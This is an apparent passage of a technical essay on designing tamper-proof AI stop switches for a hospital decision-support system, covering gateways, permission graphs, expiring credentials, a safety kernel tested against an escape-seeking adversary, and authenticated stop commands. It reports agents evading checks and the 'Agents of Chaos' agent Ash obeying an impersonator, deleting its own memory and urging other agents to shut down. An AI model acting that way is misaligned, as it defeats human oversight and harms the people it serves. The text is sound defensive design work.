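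Many software frameworks instead rely on the AI's own program to check for a stop command. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes one such framework for AI assistants in regulated industries such as healthcare. Between actions, the assistant's code has to call a function named "checkpoint". The function raises an error that ends the work if an operator has stopped the session, and waits if the operator has only paused it.

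Metere chose this over forced termination because stopping a program partway through an action can leave shared data half changed. The concern is sensible, since an abrupt halt on the ward can leave an orphaned blood test.

The drawback is that the stop takes effect only at the next checkpoint. Suppose the ordering program has a checkpoint before each round of scoring, and a change in the units of a laboratory result pushes 300 patients over the threshold. A nurse who presses the switch after the tenth order will still get the other 290. A checkpoint before each order would reduce the extra orders to one, but the hospital would rely on the supplier to include it and keep it through every update. A program caught in a loop that keeps sending orders might never reach a checkpoint.

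Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) object more generally, in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, that if a control runs inside the AI's own process, anything that can influence the AI can potentially influence the control. They examined two products for governing AI agents, Galileo Agent Control and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and found that both work only if the agent's software calls them. Galileo's own launch material describes an agent that avoided a check on one tool by acting through another. Metere accepts a similar limit for enclawed's network guard, which also runs inside the program, and tells organisations with the strictest requirements to add controls in the operating system.

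An imposed stop works whatever the program does. The hospital can also add checkpoints at which the program stops itself, provided that the halt depends only on the imposed stop. The checkpoints keep the program from sending requests that the gateway would refuse anyway.

### Building the stop from outside

The gateway should first move to its own small computer, where it would keep working when the hospital server is overloaded. Running it as a separate process on the server would prevent the ordering program from overwriting the gateway's memory, but the two would still share a processor, a disk and an administrator's account.

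Separate accounts and keys also protect the switch. The ordering program's account can submit rankings and orders to the gateway, but it cannot read or change the gateway's settings or install software. The nurse's switch digitally signs each stop command with a secret key. The gateway holds only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them, so someone who copied everything on the gateway still could not forge a stop command. The model's supplier should not have a maintenance account on the gateway. Anderson warned that when a manufacturer maintains the software that security depends on, the customer cannot rule out a hidden way in.

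The command then needs an out-of-band route. In a hospital, this can be a cable from the nurses' station to the gateway, or a network segment that the server cannot join. The steady signal that holds the gateway open travels the same way. The program must not be able to write to this channel. It should not be able to read the channel either, because its behaviour could then depend on signs that someone is about to test the switch.

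If the supplier moves to a language model, the program will give that model tools (functions it can call), such as "look up a result" or "order a blood test". The stop command should not be one of these tools. The program should also not offer any general-purpose tool, such as one that runs arbitrary commands on the server, because nobody could predict what the model might reach with it.

*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) proposes narrow tools of this kind for analysts who search company records for signs of a break-in. The AI can only suggest a search. A separate broker compares the suggestion with approved templates, limits how much data it can cover, obtains a person's approval if the search is sensitive, and runs it over a connection that cannot change any records. The design has not yet been proven in full production use. The paper warns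 that even read-only access carries risk, because a search can expose private data or mislead the analyst. This warning also applies to the ward, where the sepsis ranking changes no records but a wrong ranking can send a nurse to the wrong bed.

Finally, the program must have no route around the gateway. The laboratory's system should accept automated orders only from the gateway's account, the screen should display only what the gateway sends it, and the hospital's firewall should block all outgoing connections from the program's server except those to the gateway and the model. The most likely problem is a forgotten connection. For example, a direct link from the server to the laboratory may remain from a pilot project two years ago.

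A simple way for the hospital to look for such leftovers is to unplug the gateway for an hour, with extra staff on the ward, and see whether any ranking or order still arrives. The hospital can also regularly compare the laboratory's list of automated orders with the gateway's list. Any order that appears only on the laboratory's list must have bypassed the gateway.

### Tracing who can reach the stop command

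These steps remove the direct routes from the AI to the switch, but indirect ones are harder to see. Anderson shows permissions as a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. The table below does this for an invented version of the hospital. The job runner is a program that does routine tasks under an automation account shared by several departments. The ordering program submits jobs to it, such as reprinting specimen labels. Last year, someone in the IT department gave the shared account the right to close the gateway for monthly maintenance.

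| | Ordering program | Job runner | Stop command |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Sends scores | No access | No access |
| **Ordering program** | n/a | Submits jobs | No access |
| **Job runner** | No access | n/a | Can issue it |
| **Nurse's switch** | No access | No access | Can issue it |

A reviewer who read only the last column would approve this design, because neither the model nor the ordering program has any right to the stop command. The problem appears when the reviewer redraws the table as a graph, with an arrow from one item to another whenever the first can affect what the second does:

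model → ordering program → job runner → stop command

Non-invocability means that the graph contains no path from an AI component to the stop command. More exactly, if *R*(*a*) is everything reachable by following arrows from component *a*, the stop command must lie outside *R*(*a*) for every AI component *a*. Paths that run through a person's decision do not count, so the AI may still ask the nurse to press the switch.

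A computer can easily search for these paths by starting with the model, adding everything one arrow away, and repeating until it finds nothing new. Here the first pass adds the ordering program, the second adds the job runner and the third adds the stop command, so the design fails.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call the job runner in this example a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority to do something for a requester who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, could name a file to receive debugging information. According to University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler was also allowed to update the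 system's billing file, which ordinary users could not touch. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging information, the operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file. Because the compiler had permission, it overwrote the billing information.

Nobody had broken a rule. The compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and the operating system had no way to distinguish which one the compiler was using. The hospital's job runner has the same weakness if it accepts any job from a program allowed to submit jobs and runs it with the shared account's rights.

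The hospital can repair the graph in several places, most obviously at the last arrow. Routine automation does not need to close the gateway, so the IT department can move that right from the shared account to a maintenance account that only people use. The search from the model then ends at the job runner.

That may not be enough, because the shared account might also be able to reset the passwords of other accounts, including the new maintenance account. The path would then still exist, with one more step. The graph therefore needs arrows for the power to change permissions as well as the power to use them. Saltzer and Schroeder call it propagation when someone who has received access passes it on to others.

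A second repair is to give the ordering program its own job runner, with only the right to reprint labels. This applies least privilege again and also removes the longer path. A third is to make each job carry proof of its authority. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use whatever the ticket names. If the job runner had to present the requester's ticket instead of relying on its own rights, the ordering program could not get the gateway closed, because it would have no ticket for closing it. The Tymshare incident persuaded Hardy that capabilities were necessary. The first two repairs together are probably easier for a hospital with ordinary commercial software.

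The IT department should also run the search with other targets, such as the gateway's settings and its list of accepted keys. An AI component with a path to either could disable the switch.

This kind of analysis has a theoretical limit, because no general method can decide whether a particular right will ever reach the wrong program if programs can freely create accounts and grant rights. Metere rejected the most general form of permission table for enclawed partly for this reason. The hospital can avoid this problem by not letting any AI component create accounts or grant rights. Only people can then change the graph, and the IT department can repeat the search after each change.

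Fail-closed design can let the ordering program close the gateway, even if a permission table does not show this. If the program sent enough messages to overload the gateway, the gateway would fail and close, and the ward would lose its ranking, which is the same effect as pressing the switch. To prevent this, the gateway can read the program's messages at a fixed rate and refuse the excess, and a separate processor can handle the signal from the switch. The builders have to show that nothing the program sends can affect whether the gateway is open, which is another reason to keep it simple.

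### Permissions that run out

A stop command can take effect in two ways. In pushed revocation, the switch sends a message that withdraws the program's permission. The message normally arrives in a fraction of a second, but it may not arrive at all if the network is down. In the other method, the permission lapses unless the switch renews it, so the switch can stop the program by not renewing, and no message has to get through.

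In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends a version of this for AI agents, which he says should not be able to run indefinitely. Cloud services already offer credentials that expire after a set time.

The shorter the permission's lifetime, the better this works as an emergency stop. At worst, the nurse presses the switch just after a renewal, and the program can keep running for the permission's whole lifetime. The table compares two lifetimes, assuming that each renewal comes as the previous permission expires and that the program rescores its patients every five minutes.

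| | 10-second permission | 15-minute permission |
|---|---|---|
| Longest delay after the press | 10 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Average delay | 5 seconds | 7.5 minutes |
| Scoring rounds that can still go out | At most 1 | Up to 3 |
| Renewals per day | 8,640 | 96 |

A permission that lasts 15 minutes is reasonable for limiting the damage from a stolen password, but much too long for an emergency stop, since three more rounds of wrong orders could reach the laboratory before it expires. Ten seconds is tolerable, but it makes the ward more vulnerable to small faults, because any longer interruption stops the ranking. If the switch renews a 10-second permission every 3 seconds, two renewals in a row can be lost without any effect, and the longest delay is still 10 seconds.

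Using both methods is best for the hospital. Pressing the switch then sends a signed stop command and stops renewing the gateway's permission. The gateway closes at once if the command arrives and within 10 seconds if it does not. Using both matters more when one switch covers the whole building. If one of 40 gateways has lost its connection, the command will miss it, but its permission will still run out.

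The switch should send credential renewals to the gateway without involving the ordering program. Many cloud services let a program request a new credential when the old one is about to expire. If the ordering program did this, it could cause a halt by not making the request, as it could with the watchdog timer.

The same technique solves the problem of the frozen screen. The gateway can send the screen a signal every few seconds, and the screen can replace the ranking with a notice if 10 seconds pass without one. This would keep staff from mistaking an old list for a current one, even if someone cut the cable between the gateway and the screen.

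### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel have built a working system on these principles and published its code. Their kernel is a separate program that approves or refuses each significant action an AI agent tries to take. It has four properties, which they consider necessary for any control over an AI that might interfere with its own restraints:

- **Process separation.** The kernel runs in its own process, and the AI cannot change its code, its settings or its stored data.
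- **Enforcement on the only path.** Every significant action has to pass the kernel before it takes effect, and the AI has no other route.
- **Fail-closed behaviour.** If the kernel is unreachable or returns an invalid answer, the system denies the action. If the kernel is missing at start-up, the AI does not start.
- **External evidence.** Every approval leaves a signed record that outsiders can check.

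The first three properties restate the reference monitor and fail-safe defaults for AI agents, and the paper acknowledges that none of the four is new. It argues that competing products lack the second property, because in each the agent's side decides whether to call the control. The kernel's builders also address the problem of changing permissions by fixing, at compile time, the list of requests it can receive, so an agent cannot add a new kind of request while the kernel is running.

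Part of the design comes with two machine-checked proofs, in which a computer verifies that a statement holds in every possible case. The first, made with a tool called Z3, covers a simplified mathematical model of the checks. It shows that if the system is set to fail closed and the gate reports that all is well, then the kernel allowed the action and no communication error occurred.

The second, made with a tool called Kani, concerns a function in the actual program. The function is part of a circuit breaker, which blocks requests after repeated errors from the kernel, waits, and then sends a single trial request. The function's inputs are the breaker's state (one of three values), whether the wait is over, and whether a trial is already under way, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Kani confirmed that the function never lets a request through during the wait and never allows two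 trials at once.

The machine-checked proofs do not cover the whole system. Dobrin and Chmiel tested the code that signs approvals, evaluates policy and keeps the log, but they have not proved it correct. The second proof also assumes that the breaker knows whether the kernel is reachable, which they have yet to confirm under heavy load. Neither proof shows that a particular organisation has left no second route around the kernel, so each organisation has to establish that for itself.

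The main experiment put the kernel in charge of an AI system that modifies its own components. It ran on an exact copy of the production system, with an adversary built to escape. The adversary attempted 1,000 modifications. The kernel refused all 704 that targeted the protected core, which includes the policy and the kernel itself, and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. The experimenters then engaged the kill switch, which sets the AI's permitted autonomy to zero, and the adversary attempted 300 more modifications. The kernel refused all of them, including 91 harmless ones. In a separate test with the kill switch engaged, the kernel refused even a genuine operator instruction that it had previously accepted, as an emergency stop should.

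The variety of the 704 attempts matters more than their number, because someone who finds a method that works can use it every time. The lack of any successes therefore doesn't show that the true success rate is below about 0.4%, as it would with 95% confidence if the attempts were independent samples of one kind of attack. Dobrin and Chmiel describe the result as evidence about the kinds of attack they tried, and they have not yet commissioned an outside team to attack a live installation. Anderson argued in 1972 that when hired testers fail to break into a system, its security remains unknown.

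The authors state other limits. They assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the program that supplies the kernel's policy. They recorded the kernel's decisions but did not confirm that the changes it allowed had a lasting effect. An operator who misuses the signing key can bypass the kernel, although outsiders may be able to detect the misuse afterwards.

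Two of the limits matter particularly for decision support. The first is that the kernel controls actions but does not filter text, and half of what the sepsis system produces is advice on a screen. A hospital that adopted the kernel would have to treat displaying a ranking as an action that needs approval. The second is that flooding the kernel with requests causes an outage. Because the kernel fails closed, the flood does not bypass it, but the paper leaves dealing with the outage to whoever runs the system. The design therefore gives good reason to think that an AI could not disable the switch, but weaker reason to think that it could not cause a halt.

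The kernel's developers first wrote it in the programming language Python and later rewrote it in Rust. Before changing over, they ran 1,000 requests through both versions and got matching output every time. After deployment, a fuller daily comparison found nine differences on its first run. A hospital should therefore repeat its full set of tests on the live gateway after every update, even one that looks small.

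### Separate hardware

A switch that runs as a separate process may still share an operating system and a processor with the AI. If the AI gained control of the operating system, it could interfere with anything running on it, including the switch. Putting the switch on different hardware removes the dependence on shared components.

The chipmaker NVIDIA launched a commercial product of this kind, Sentry, in September 2026. NVIDIA (2026) describes Sentry as software that runs on a BlueField-4, a unit with its own processors that handles a server's network traffic. The agent runs on the server's main processor, and the BlueField-4 sits on the agent's only path to the model. Sentry can therefore inspect what passes between them without relying on what the agent reports, and it also examines the agent's memory. If an agent tries to cross a boundary that its owner has set, Sentry can cut it off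 within milliseconds, according to the company.

This adds a control that should keep working even if an intruder or the AI takes over the whole server. It covers only boundaries that someone has defined beforehand, so Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* calls it a safety net and not a universal off-switch. A sepsis model that ranked patients wrongly would not cross any boundary. Sentry also uses AI models to classify an agent's messages, and under non-invocability those classifiers must not be able to trigger the halt.

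Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) notes that Sentry is part of a reference design for data centres and requires supported hardware, which an ordinary hospital server is unlikely to have. Sentry's position is also a problem, because the ordering program could still act on the scores it already has. The sepsis supplier might want Sentry in its data centre, but the hospital would still need its gateway.

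A hospital can get much of the benefit from a relay, an electrically operated switch that costs very little. The relay sits in the cable between the gateway and the ward, and current from the nurse's button holds it closed. Pressing the button or losing power stops the current, and a spring then opens the relay. No software can prevent this. But a relay cannot finish an order or display a notice, so it should open a second or two after the gateway has had time to close properly. Anyone who can reach the button can also use it.

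Some proposals would build the off-switch into AI chips. The permission to run Nitzberg's proposed chip would lapse unless the chip received a fresh message from the authorities every minute. The authorities could therefore stop a model whose owner was unwilling or unable to act, which no hospital gateway can do. But whoever sends the messages would have power over every customer of every data centre, and a fault at the sender could halt them all within a minute. On the ward, scores would stop arriving, and the gateway would have to treat this as a fault and take down the old ranking.

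## Who may press the switch, and how does it check them without losing time?

Even when the AI cannot reach the switch, the hospital has to decide who may use it. Perez calls this interruption authority (who may stop what) and argues that engineering alone cannot settle it.

A stop command should pass three checks. Authentication establishes who is asking, authorisation establishes whether that person may order this particular stop, and a third check confirms that the command is fresh and unaltered. Any of these can fail while the others succeed. If a visitor uses a nurse's password, authentication has failed, even though the nurse has the right to stop the ranking. If a nurse on ward 3 turns off the ranking on ward 7, the system has identified the nurse correctly but should not have allowed the stop. If an intruder records a genuine stop command on Monday and sends it again on Thursday night,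 the command still names an authorised person and carries a valid signature, but it is no longer fresh.

The hospital's list of authorised people should probably be longer than its security staff would like. Suppose only the nurse in charge, who is away from the station a fifth of the time, may stop the ward's ranking. One emergency in five then begins with a search for the nurse. With three authorised people, each away a fifth of the time independently of the others, all three are away only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. Each extra person could misuse the switch, but that risk seems acceptable for a single ward. The list of people who may stop the ranking for the whole building can be much shorter.

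### An authenticated stop, step by step

Suppose the ward's switch is a small panel at the nurses' station, with its own cable to the gateway. The panel checks who is pressing the switch, so the gateway can stay simple and check only the command. The panel can also store its own copy of the staff list, so a stop does not depend on the hospital's login server.

The nurse signs in at the start of the shift by holding a security key to the panel and entering a PIN. The key is a small device on a lanyard that contains a secret number and never releases it. The panel sends the key a random number, the key signs it, and the panel verifies the signature. The key also signs the identity of the system that sent the request. This makes the sign-in phishing-resistant, because a fake login page that could capture a typed password would receive only a signature that the real panel rejects.

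Signing in opens a session. On the ward, the session exists only in the panel's memory, so nobody can use it from another machine. The duty manager, who may stop the ranking in the whole building, uses a dedicated office terminal, which needs a session across a network. The stop service gives this terminal a session secret, which is a long random number. In the simplest method, the terminal sends the secret with each later request as a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. *Session Management*, guidance from the American standards agency NIST, describes a safer method, in which the terminal proves that it has the secret without sending it. Keeping the secret in protected hardware makes it harder for malicious software to steal.

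When something goes wrong, the nurse presses the stop button and touches the security key to the panel. The touch takes about two seconds and shows that an authorised person is present and intends to act. Without it, anyone who found the panel unattended could use the open session.

The panel then sends the gateway a short message:

- stop all AI output on ward 7
- ordered by staff member 2205
- 02:14:07 on 5 March
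- command number 81946

The panel signs the whole message, so changing "ward 7" to "all wards" would invalidate the signature. The command number is a nonce, which means the panel uses it only once. The gateway closes if the signature is valid, the message names the gateway's own ward, the time is within the last two minutes and the command number is new.

The time check rejects any command more than two minutes old, so an intruder cannot reuse Monday's command on Thursday. If the intruder resends a command within two minutes, the number check rejects it. The gateway therefore has to store only the last two minutes' worth of numbers.

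The time check can also reject a genuine stop command. If the gateway's clock is three minutes wrong, every stop command appears to be either too old or dated in the future. The ward is still protected, because once the panel has checked the nurse, it also stops renewing the gateway's 10-second permission.

Each of those renewals needs its own signature and number. If they were all identical, an intruder could record one and keep sending it, which would hold the gateway open if the stop command had failed to arrive. This is more serious than replaying an old stop command, which would leave the ward without its ranking for a while.

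### How long a session may last

If sessions never ended, everyone on the ward could use one nurse's sign-in for weeks. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, part of the July 2025 revision of SP 800-63B, sets two time limits on sessions. The overall limit runs from the last sign-in, and the inactivity limit runs from the user's last activity.

| Level | What the person has to prove | Overall limit | Inactivity limit |
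|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control of at least one authenticator, such as a password | 30 days (recommended) | Optional |
| 2 | Two factors, such as a device and a password | 24 hours (recommended) | 1 hour (recommended) |
| 3 | Two factors, including a phishing-resistant key that nobody can copy off its device | 12 hours (required) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

The nurse's security key and PIN can meet level 3, but passkeys that synchronise between a person's phone and laptop cannot, because synchronising sends a copy of the key off the device.

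A 12-hour nursing shift only just fits the overall limit. If the handover runs late, the session ends while the nurse is still responsible for the ward. NIST allows a system to warn people before a session expires, and signing in again resets both time limits. The panel could therefore prompt the nurse to sign in again during a quiet moment mid-shift.

The inactivity limit is poorly suited to a stop panel. A nurse may not need the panel for months, and keeping a session active for a 12-hour shift would mean touching it about 48 times, once every 15 minutes. People get round such demands by leaving the key in the panel or writing the PIN on a sticker. NIST notes that asking for credentials too often encourages workarounds that defeat the purpose of asking.

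The hospital has good reasons to set a longer inactivity limit. NIST lets organisations consider whether the equipment is in a restricted area, and extend the limits where stronger technology ties the session to a device. They must document the limits they choose. The inactivity limit is meant to catch people who have walked away without logging out, and the touch at the moment of the stop already does that, provided the nurse took the key along. A 12-hour session without a short inactivity limit therefore seems reasonable for a panel that can only stop one ward's AI, but not for a terminal that can also change the gateway's settings.

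### Why the AI must stay out of the session

An AI component with access to the session could send a command that passes every check. The hospital therefore has to prevent the AI from having its own session, seeing the secret for anyone else's session, or inheriting a session that a person has opened.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) shows why an AI should not hold a session, even if it has no wish to misuse one. The researchers tried to manipulate AI agents that used e-mail and the chat service Discord. One researcher, who did not own the agent Ash, persuaded it to write a "constitution" for running a Discord channel and keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher later edited the document to add "holidays" on which Ash had to behave in a particular way. The instructions for one holiday encouraged Ash to get other agents to shut down, and it tried. If Ash had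 held a session on a kill-switch, its stop command would have carried a genuine signature.

An AI can see a session secret if the secret appears in something the AI reads, such as a web page or an error log. If the secret is a bearer token, the AI needs nothing else to use it. NIST requires that session secrets be unavailable to intermediaries between the two ends of the session, and an AI assistant that reads a user's network traffic or screen would be an intermediary.

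It is easier to overlook that an AI can inherit a person's right to press the switch. A program that someone starts while logged in usually acts with that person's rights. If the hospital moved the duty manager's stop page to an ordinary office computer, and the manager let an AI assistant operate the browser, the assistant could click on anything the manager could. Assistants also often receive access tokens, which let software use a service on a person's behalf. NIST warns that such a token may remain valid long after the person has left, and forbids services to treat it alone as a sign that the person is present. Requiring a touch of the security key for every stop prevents an assistant from using inherited rights to press the switch, since software cannot touch the key.

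### A stranger with the owner's name

The AI should not check identities either. *Agents of Chaos* also describes the display-name case that Perez cites. A researcher who was not Ash's owner asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash grew suspicious and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent user number did not match and refused.

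The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions in this channel, and it accepted the researcher as its owner because of the name and the tone of the messages. It deleted the files holding its memory, its tool settings and its records of dealings with people, and let the researcher reassign administrative access. Shapira and colleagues also list a system shutdown among the requests Ash complied with, although they describe the exchange they reproduce as only the beginning of preparations for one.

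They suggest writing the owner's permanent user number into the agent's instructions. This would have helped on Discord, but the language model would still have made the comparison, and a stranger might have persuaded it to ignore the result. A few lines of ordinary code can compare the two numbers without reading the accompanying message.

Ash also gave way to someone whose identity was never in doubt. It had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them complained. The researcher rejected each remedy that Ash offered and demanded a larger one, until Ash agreed to leave the server and refused to respond to other users. It reversed this decision only when its owner stepped in, more than an hour after it had first agreed to go. Authentication would not have prevented this, because Ash treated a fair complaint as authority to take it out of service, which the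 researcher did not have.

A request in a chat window should therefore never count as a stop command. If the sepsis supplier adds a chat assistant and a nurse types "stop" into it, the assistant can tell the nurse where the panel is.

### Trains that stopped for anyone with a radio

Poland's railways had an emergency radio stop signal that did not check who sent it. On the night of 25–26 August 2023, someone broadcast the signal near Szczecin. More than 20 trains halted, and traffic resumed at around two in the morning, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. After further incidents elsewhere over the weekend, officials said by Monday that nearly 100 trains had been stopped or delayed in at least four regions (Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023)). On Tuesday another 25 trains stopped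 in four regions, Reuters reported in *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023). By then, police had arrested two men, one of them a serving police officer.

The signal was a short sequence of tones, sent on an unencrypted radio channel, that opened a valve in a train's air brakes. Newswav's *Unidentified assailants use radio signals to halt Polish trains* repeats this explanation, which the security expert Lukasz Olejnik gave to a Polish newspaper. The equipment needed to send the signal was widely available and cost about $30, according to a Wired report that ASIS International cites in *Polish pranksters or Russian saboteurs*.

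The tones were the same every time and did not identify the sender, the intended trains or when the danger had arisen, so a receiver could not have made any of the three checks. They were simple so that a railway worker who sees an obstruction can halt every train in range without looking up any train's number. The false alarms did no physical harm, and the rail operator's spokesperson said that passengers had not been in danger (TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*).

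Replacing the tones with an authenticated signal would not keep outsiders from stopping trains. Railways also use a digital radio system called GSM-R, and an expert quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* pointed out that trains using it brake automatically when they lose the connection. Someone can therefore stop trains by jamming the radio, without forging a command. Jamming can also stop more trains, because one control centre serves many more of them than the old signal reaches.

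The hospital's fail-closed gateway has the same weakness, since anyone who cuts the cable from the panel turns off the ranking without signing in. This is tolerable for one ward, particularly if the cable runs only through staff areas. Running the signals for all 40 wards through a single box would be unwise, because one cut or fault would have the same effect as the building-wide switch.

### Why a factory button has no password

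Anyone can press the red stop button on a lathe without identifying themselves, because a worker whose sleeve is caught in the machine cannot enter a PIN, and a colleague who runs over to help may not have a login.

Industrial security rules protect this kind of access. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), part of the IEC 62443 family of standards for control systems, warns that security measures should not be able to disable essential functions, including emergency procedures, as office-style security often can. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an industry guide to the same family, applies this rule to logins, stating that access control must not prevent essential functions from operating. Those functions include the safety system and the operator's ability to see and control the equipment.

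*Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), a draft amendment from the European standards body CENELEC, says it is essential that identity checks do not prevent local emergency actions. It also allows an authorised user to switch off the login on equipment in a physically secured area. The draft is still out for comment.

In its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers computers that control physical equipment, NIST accepts that many operators stay logged on at all times. It lets organisations relax the automatic screen lock where an emergency needs an immediate response. It also exempts accounts needed for continuous operation from the usual limit on failed logins. If the ward's panel locked after five wrong PINs, anyone could disable the switch by entering them, so the panel should raise an alarm instead.

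But NIST is stricter about remote commands. For systems where a failure would have moderate or severe effects, it adds a requirement to authenticate them, because a false command could cause injury or death. Control PE-10 in SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, similarly calls for an emergency power shutoff switch that authorised staff can easily reach and that is protected against unauthorised use.

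Much of the apparent conflict between the factory button and the Polish trains comes from the difference between local and remote commands. A factory button stops one machine, and someone has to walk up to it, where colleagues can see them. The radio signal let an unseen person stop every train in range from a distance. A button in a staff area that affects one ward can safely use a lighter check than a command sent over a network.

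### What a few seconds are worth

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much delay an identity check can justify. Suppose that the ward has two real emergencies a year, and each second of delay in stopping the AI costs 1 unit of harm. Without a check, there is also one wrongful stop a year, which costs 100 units. A check that adds *d* seconds to each emergency costs 2*d* units a year. If it prevents the wrongful stop, it is worthwhile as long as

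2 × 1 × *d* < 1 × 100, which means *d* < 50 seconds.

The longest acceptable delay depends heavily on how much harm each second of delay does. While the program is sending out hundreds of wrong orders, each second might do 10 units of harm instead of 1, and the limit falls to 5 seconds. If the check prevents only half the wrongful stops, the limit falls to 2.5 seconds.

The table applies the original numbers to several arrangements. The delays and the shares of wrongful stops prevented are also invented.

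| Arrangement | Delay in an emergency | Wrongful stops prevented | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open button, no check | 0 seconds | None | 100 |
| Full sign-in at the moment of the stop | 40 seconds | All | 80 |
| Session from the start of the shift, then a touch | 3 seconds | All | 6 |
| Open button in a staff-only room | 0 seconds | 60% | 40 |
| Approval by a second person | 3 minutes | All | 360 |

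Opening the session in advance looks far better than anything else, but the table's figures are for a login that always works. Suppose the login fails in one emergency out of 20, because the nurse has lost the key or the session has expired, and fixing this takes ten minutes. The average delay rises from 3 seconds to about 33, and the yearly cost from 6 units to 66. The open button in the staff-only room then does better. A hospital should therefore worry more about what happens when the check fails than about whether it takes two seconds or four.

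### Moving the check out of the emergency

The best arrangements do most of the checking before or after the emergency.

If nurses sign in at the start of the shift, their identity has already been checked when they need the switch. The weak point is the handover, when the outgoing nurse has signed out and the incoming one has not yet signed in. NIST mentions a "log-over" capability for systems in continuous operation. On the ward, the panel could keep the outgoing nurse's session open until the incoming nurse has signed in, so that someone can always stop the AI with a touch. If nobody takes over before the session expires, the panel should sound an alert and not just show a login screen.

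A button in a controlled room needs no separate identity check, because the door already limits who can reach it. This suits a server room with a badge reader better than a ward, where cleaners, visitors and patients pass the nurses' station all day. NIST accepts physical access control as a substitute for a login, but cautions that it may be too coarse when people need access to different functions. Since everyone who can enter the server room can press every button in it, the buttons there should only be able to stop the AI.

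Emergency access lets a person use the switch first and be checked afterwards. The panel could have a second button, under a hinged cover, that works without a key or a PIN. Lifting the cover would set off a loud alarm, and a manager would review every use by the next day. CENELEC's draft describes a similar feature, a supervisor override, which temporarily gives an operator extra powers in an emergency without a new login and records the use.

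This would fix the weakness in the calculation above. If a nurse whose login fails can use the covered button within 15 seconds, the average delay is under 4 seconds. If one wrongful stop in ten still gets through via the covered button, the yearly cost is then about 17 units, compared with 66 for the login alone and 40 for the open button in the staff-only room.

The review deters misuse only if the hospital can find out who lifted the cover. Where the equipment cannot identify the person, NIST suggests cameras or physical security systems such as door records. The manager should also count how often staff use the covered button. If they use it every week, the ordinary login is too slow or too unreliable, and the hospital should fix the login instead of reprimanding the nurses. The covered button should stop the AI only in its own ward, and it should not be able to restart the AI or change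 settings.

Another approach is to let one person stop the AI but require two to restart it. An authorised person can then act at once on a suspicion, but nobody can put a faulty system back into service alone. The rule does not prevent wrongful stops, and it may prolong them. If finding a second approver extends an unnecessary outage from one hour to two, the loss rises from about 100 units to 200. The hospital should therefore have two people available to approve a restart on every shift, including at night.

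### When a stop should need two people

Requiring two people to approve a stop protects against an authorised person who makes a bad decision or acts maliciously. An identity check does not, because that person would pass it.

On a single ward, requiring a second approval rarely prevents enough harm to justify the delay. Suppose that authorised staff wrongly stop the ranking once every five years, causing 100 units of harm, or an average of 20 units a year. If there are two emergencies a year and each second of delay causes 1 unit of harm, a second approval is worthwhile only if it takes less than 10 seconds. At night, with one nurse on the ward and the other approver asleep at home, it could take many minutes.

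A second approval also makes the switch less dependable. If each of two people can respond within a minute 90% of the time, independently of each other, both can respond only 81% of the time. If either one may act alone, somebody can respond 99% of the time. When both must approve, someone who wanted to keep a harmful AI running would only have to distract or block one of them.

CENELEC's draft takes a similar approach, including dual approval only at its highest security level. Its example is a change to the set point of a critical industrial process, where acting correctly matters more than acting at once. According to the draft, dual approval is not typically used when people must respond immediately to protect health, safety or the environment, as in an emergency shutdown.

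The longest acceptable wait for the building-wide switch is still 10 seconds. A wrongful stop there affects 40 wards, but so does a delay in a real emergency, so both sides of the calculation grow by the same factor.

Local switches allow a longer wait before the building-wide stop. If nurses on nine wards out of ten have already stopped their own AI, each further second of delay harms only the remaining four wards. The acceptable wait is then ten times as long, 100 seconds, which may be enough for the duty manager to reach an on-call colleague. The hospital could reasonably require two people for the building-wide stop if every ward has its own working switch and staff know how to use it. It should not rely on local switches for faults that nurses are unlikely to notice, such as a ranking that has become slightly wrong everywhere.

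Two-person approval is easier to justify for steps that follow a stop and are hard to undo. Once the gateway is shut, there is usually time to get a second person's approval before anyone wipes the program's server or cancels the supplier's access. The supplier should also require two of its staff to approve shutting down the model for every customer, as long as each hospital can close its own gateway. If some hospitals have no gateway, waiting for the second approval could leave them with a dangerous system they cannot stop.

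## What should the record of a shutdown contain, and how is it protected?

When someone turns off the ranking on a ward at night, a manager later has to decide whether the stop was justified, and the supplier has to find the fault. If a patient deteriorated while the ranking was off, the family and perhaps a court will ask who turned it off and what that person could see at the time.

Logs designed for AI decisions can fail to identify the person who intervened. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) includes a sample log entry for AI agents that help release new software. The entry records the time, the model, the proposed action, the agent's confidence and the version of the policy that allowed the action. It also records whether somebody overrode the agent, but not who. The law offers little guidance on what to add. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance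 and found none that fully specified what an organisation must preserve when it stops a system.

### One entry in full

The hospital keeps the log on a small separate computer called the recorder. The panel, the gateway and the screen send messages to it, and the ordering program has no account on it.

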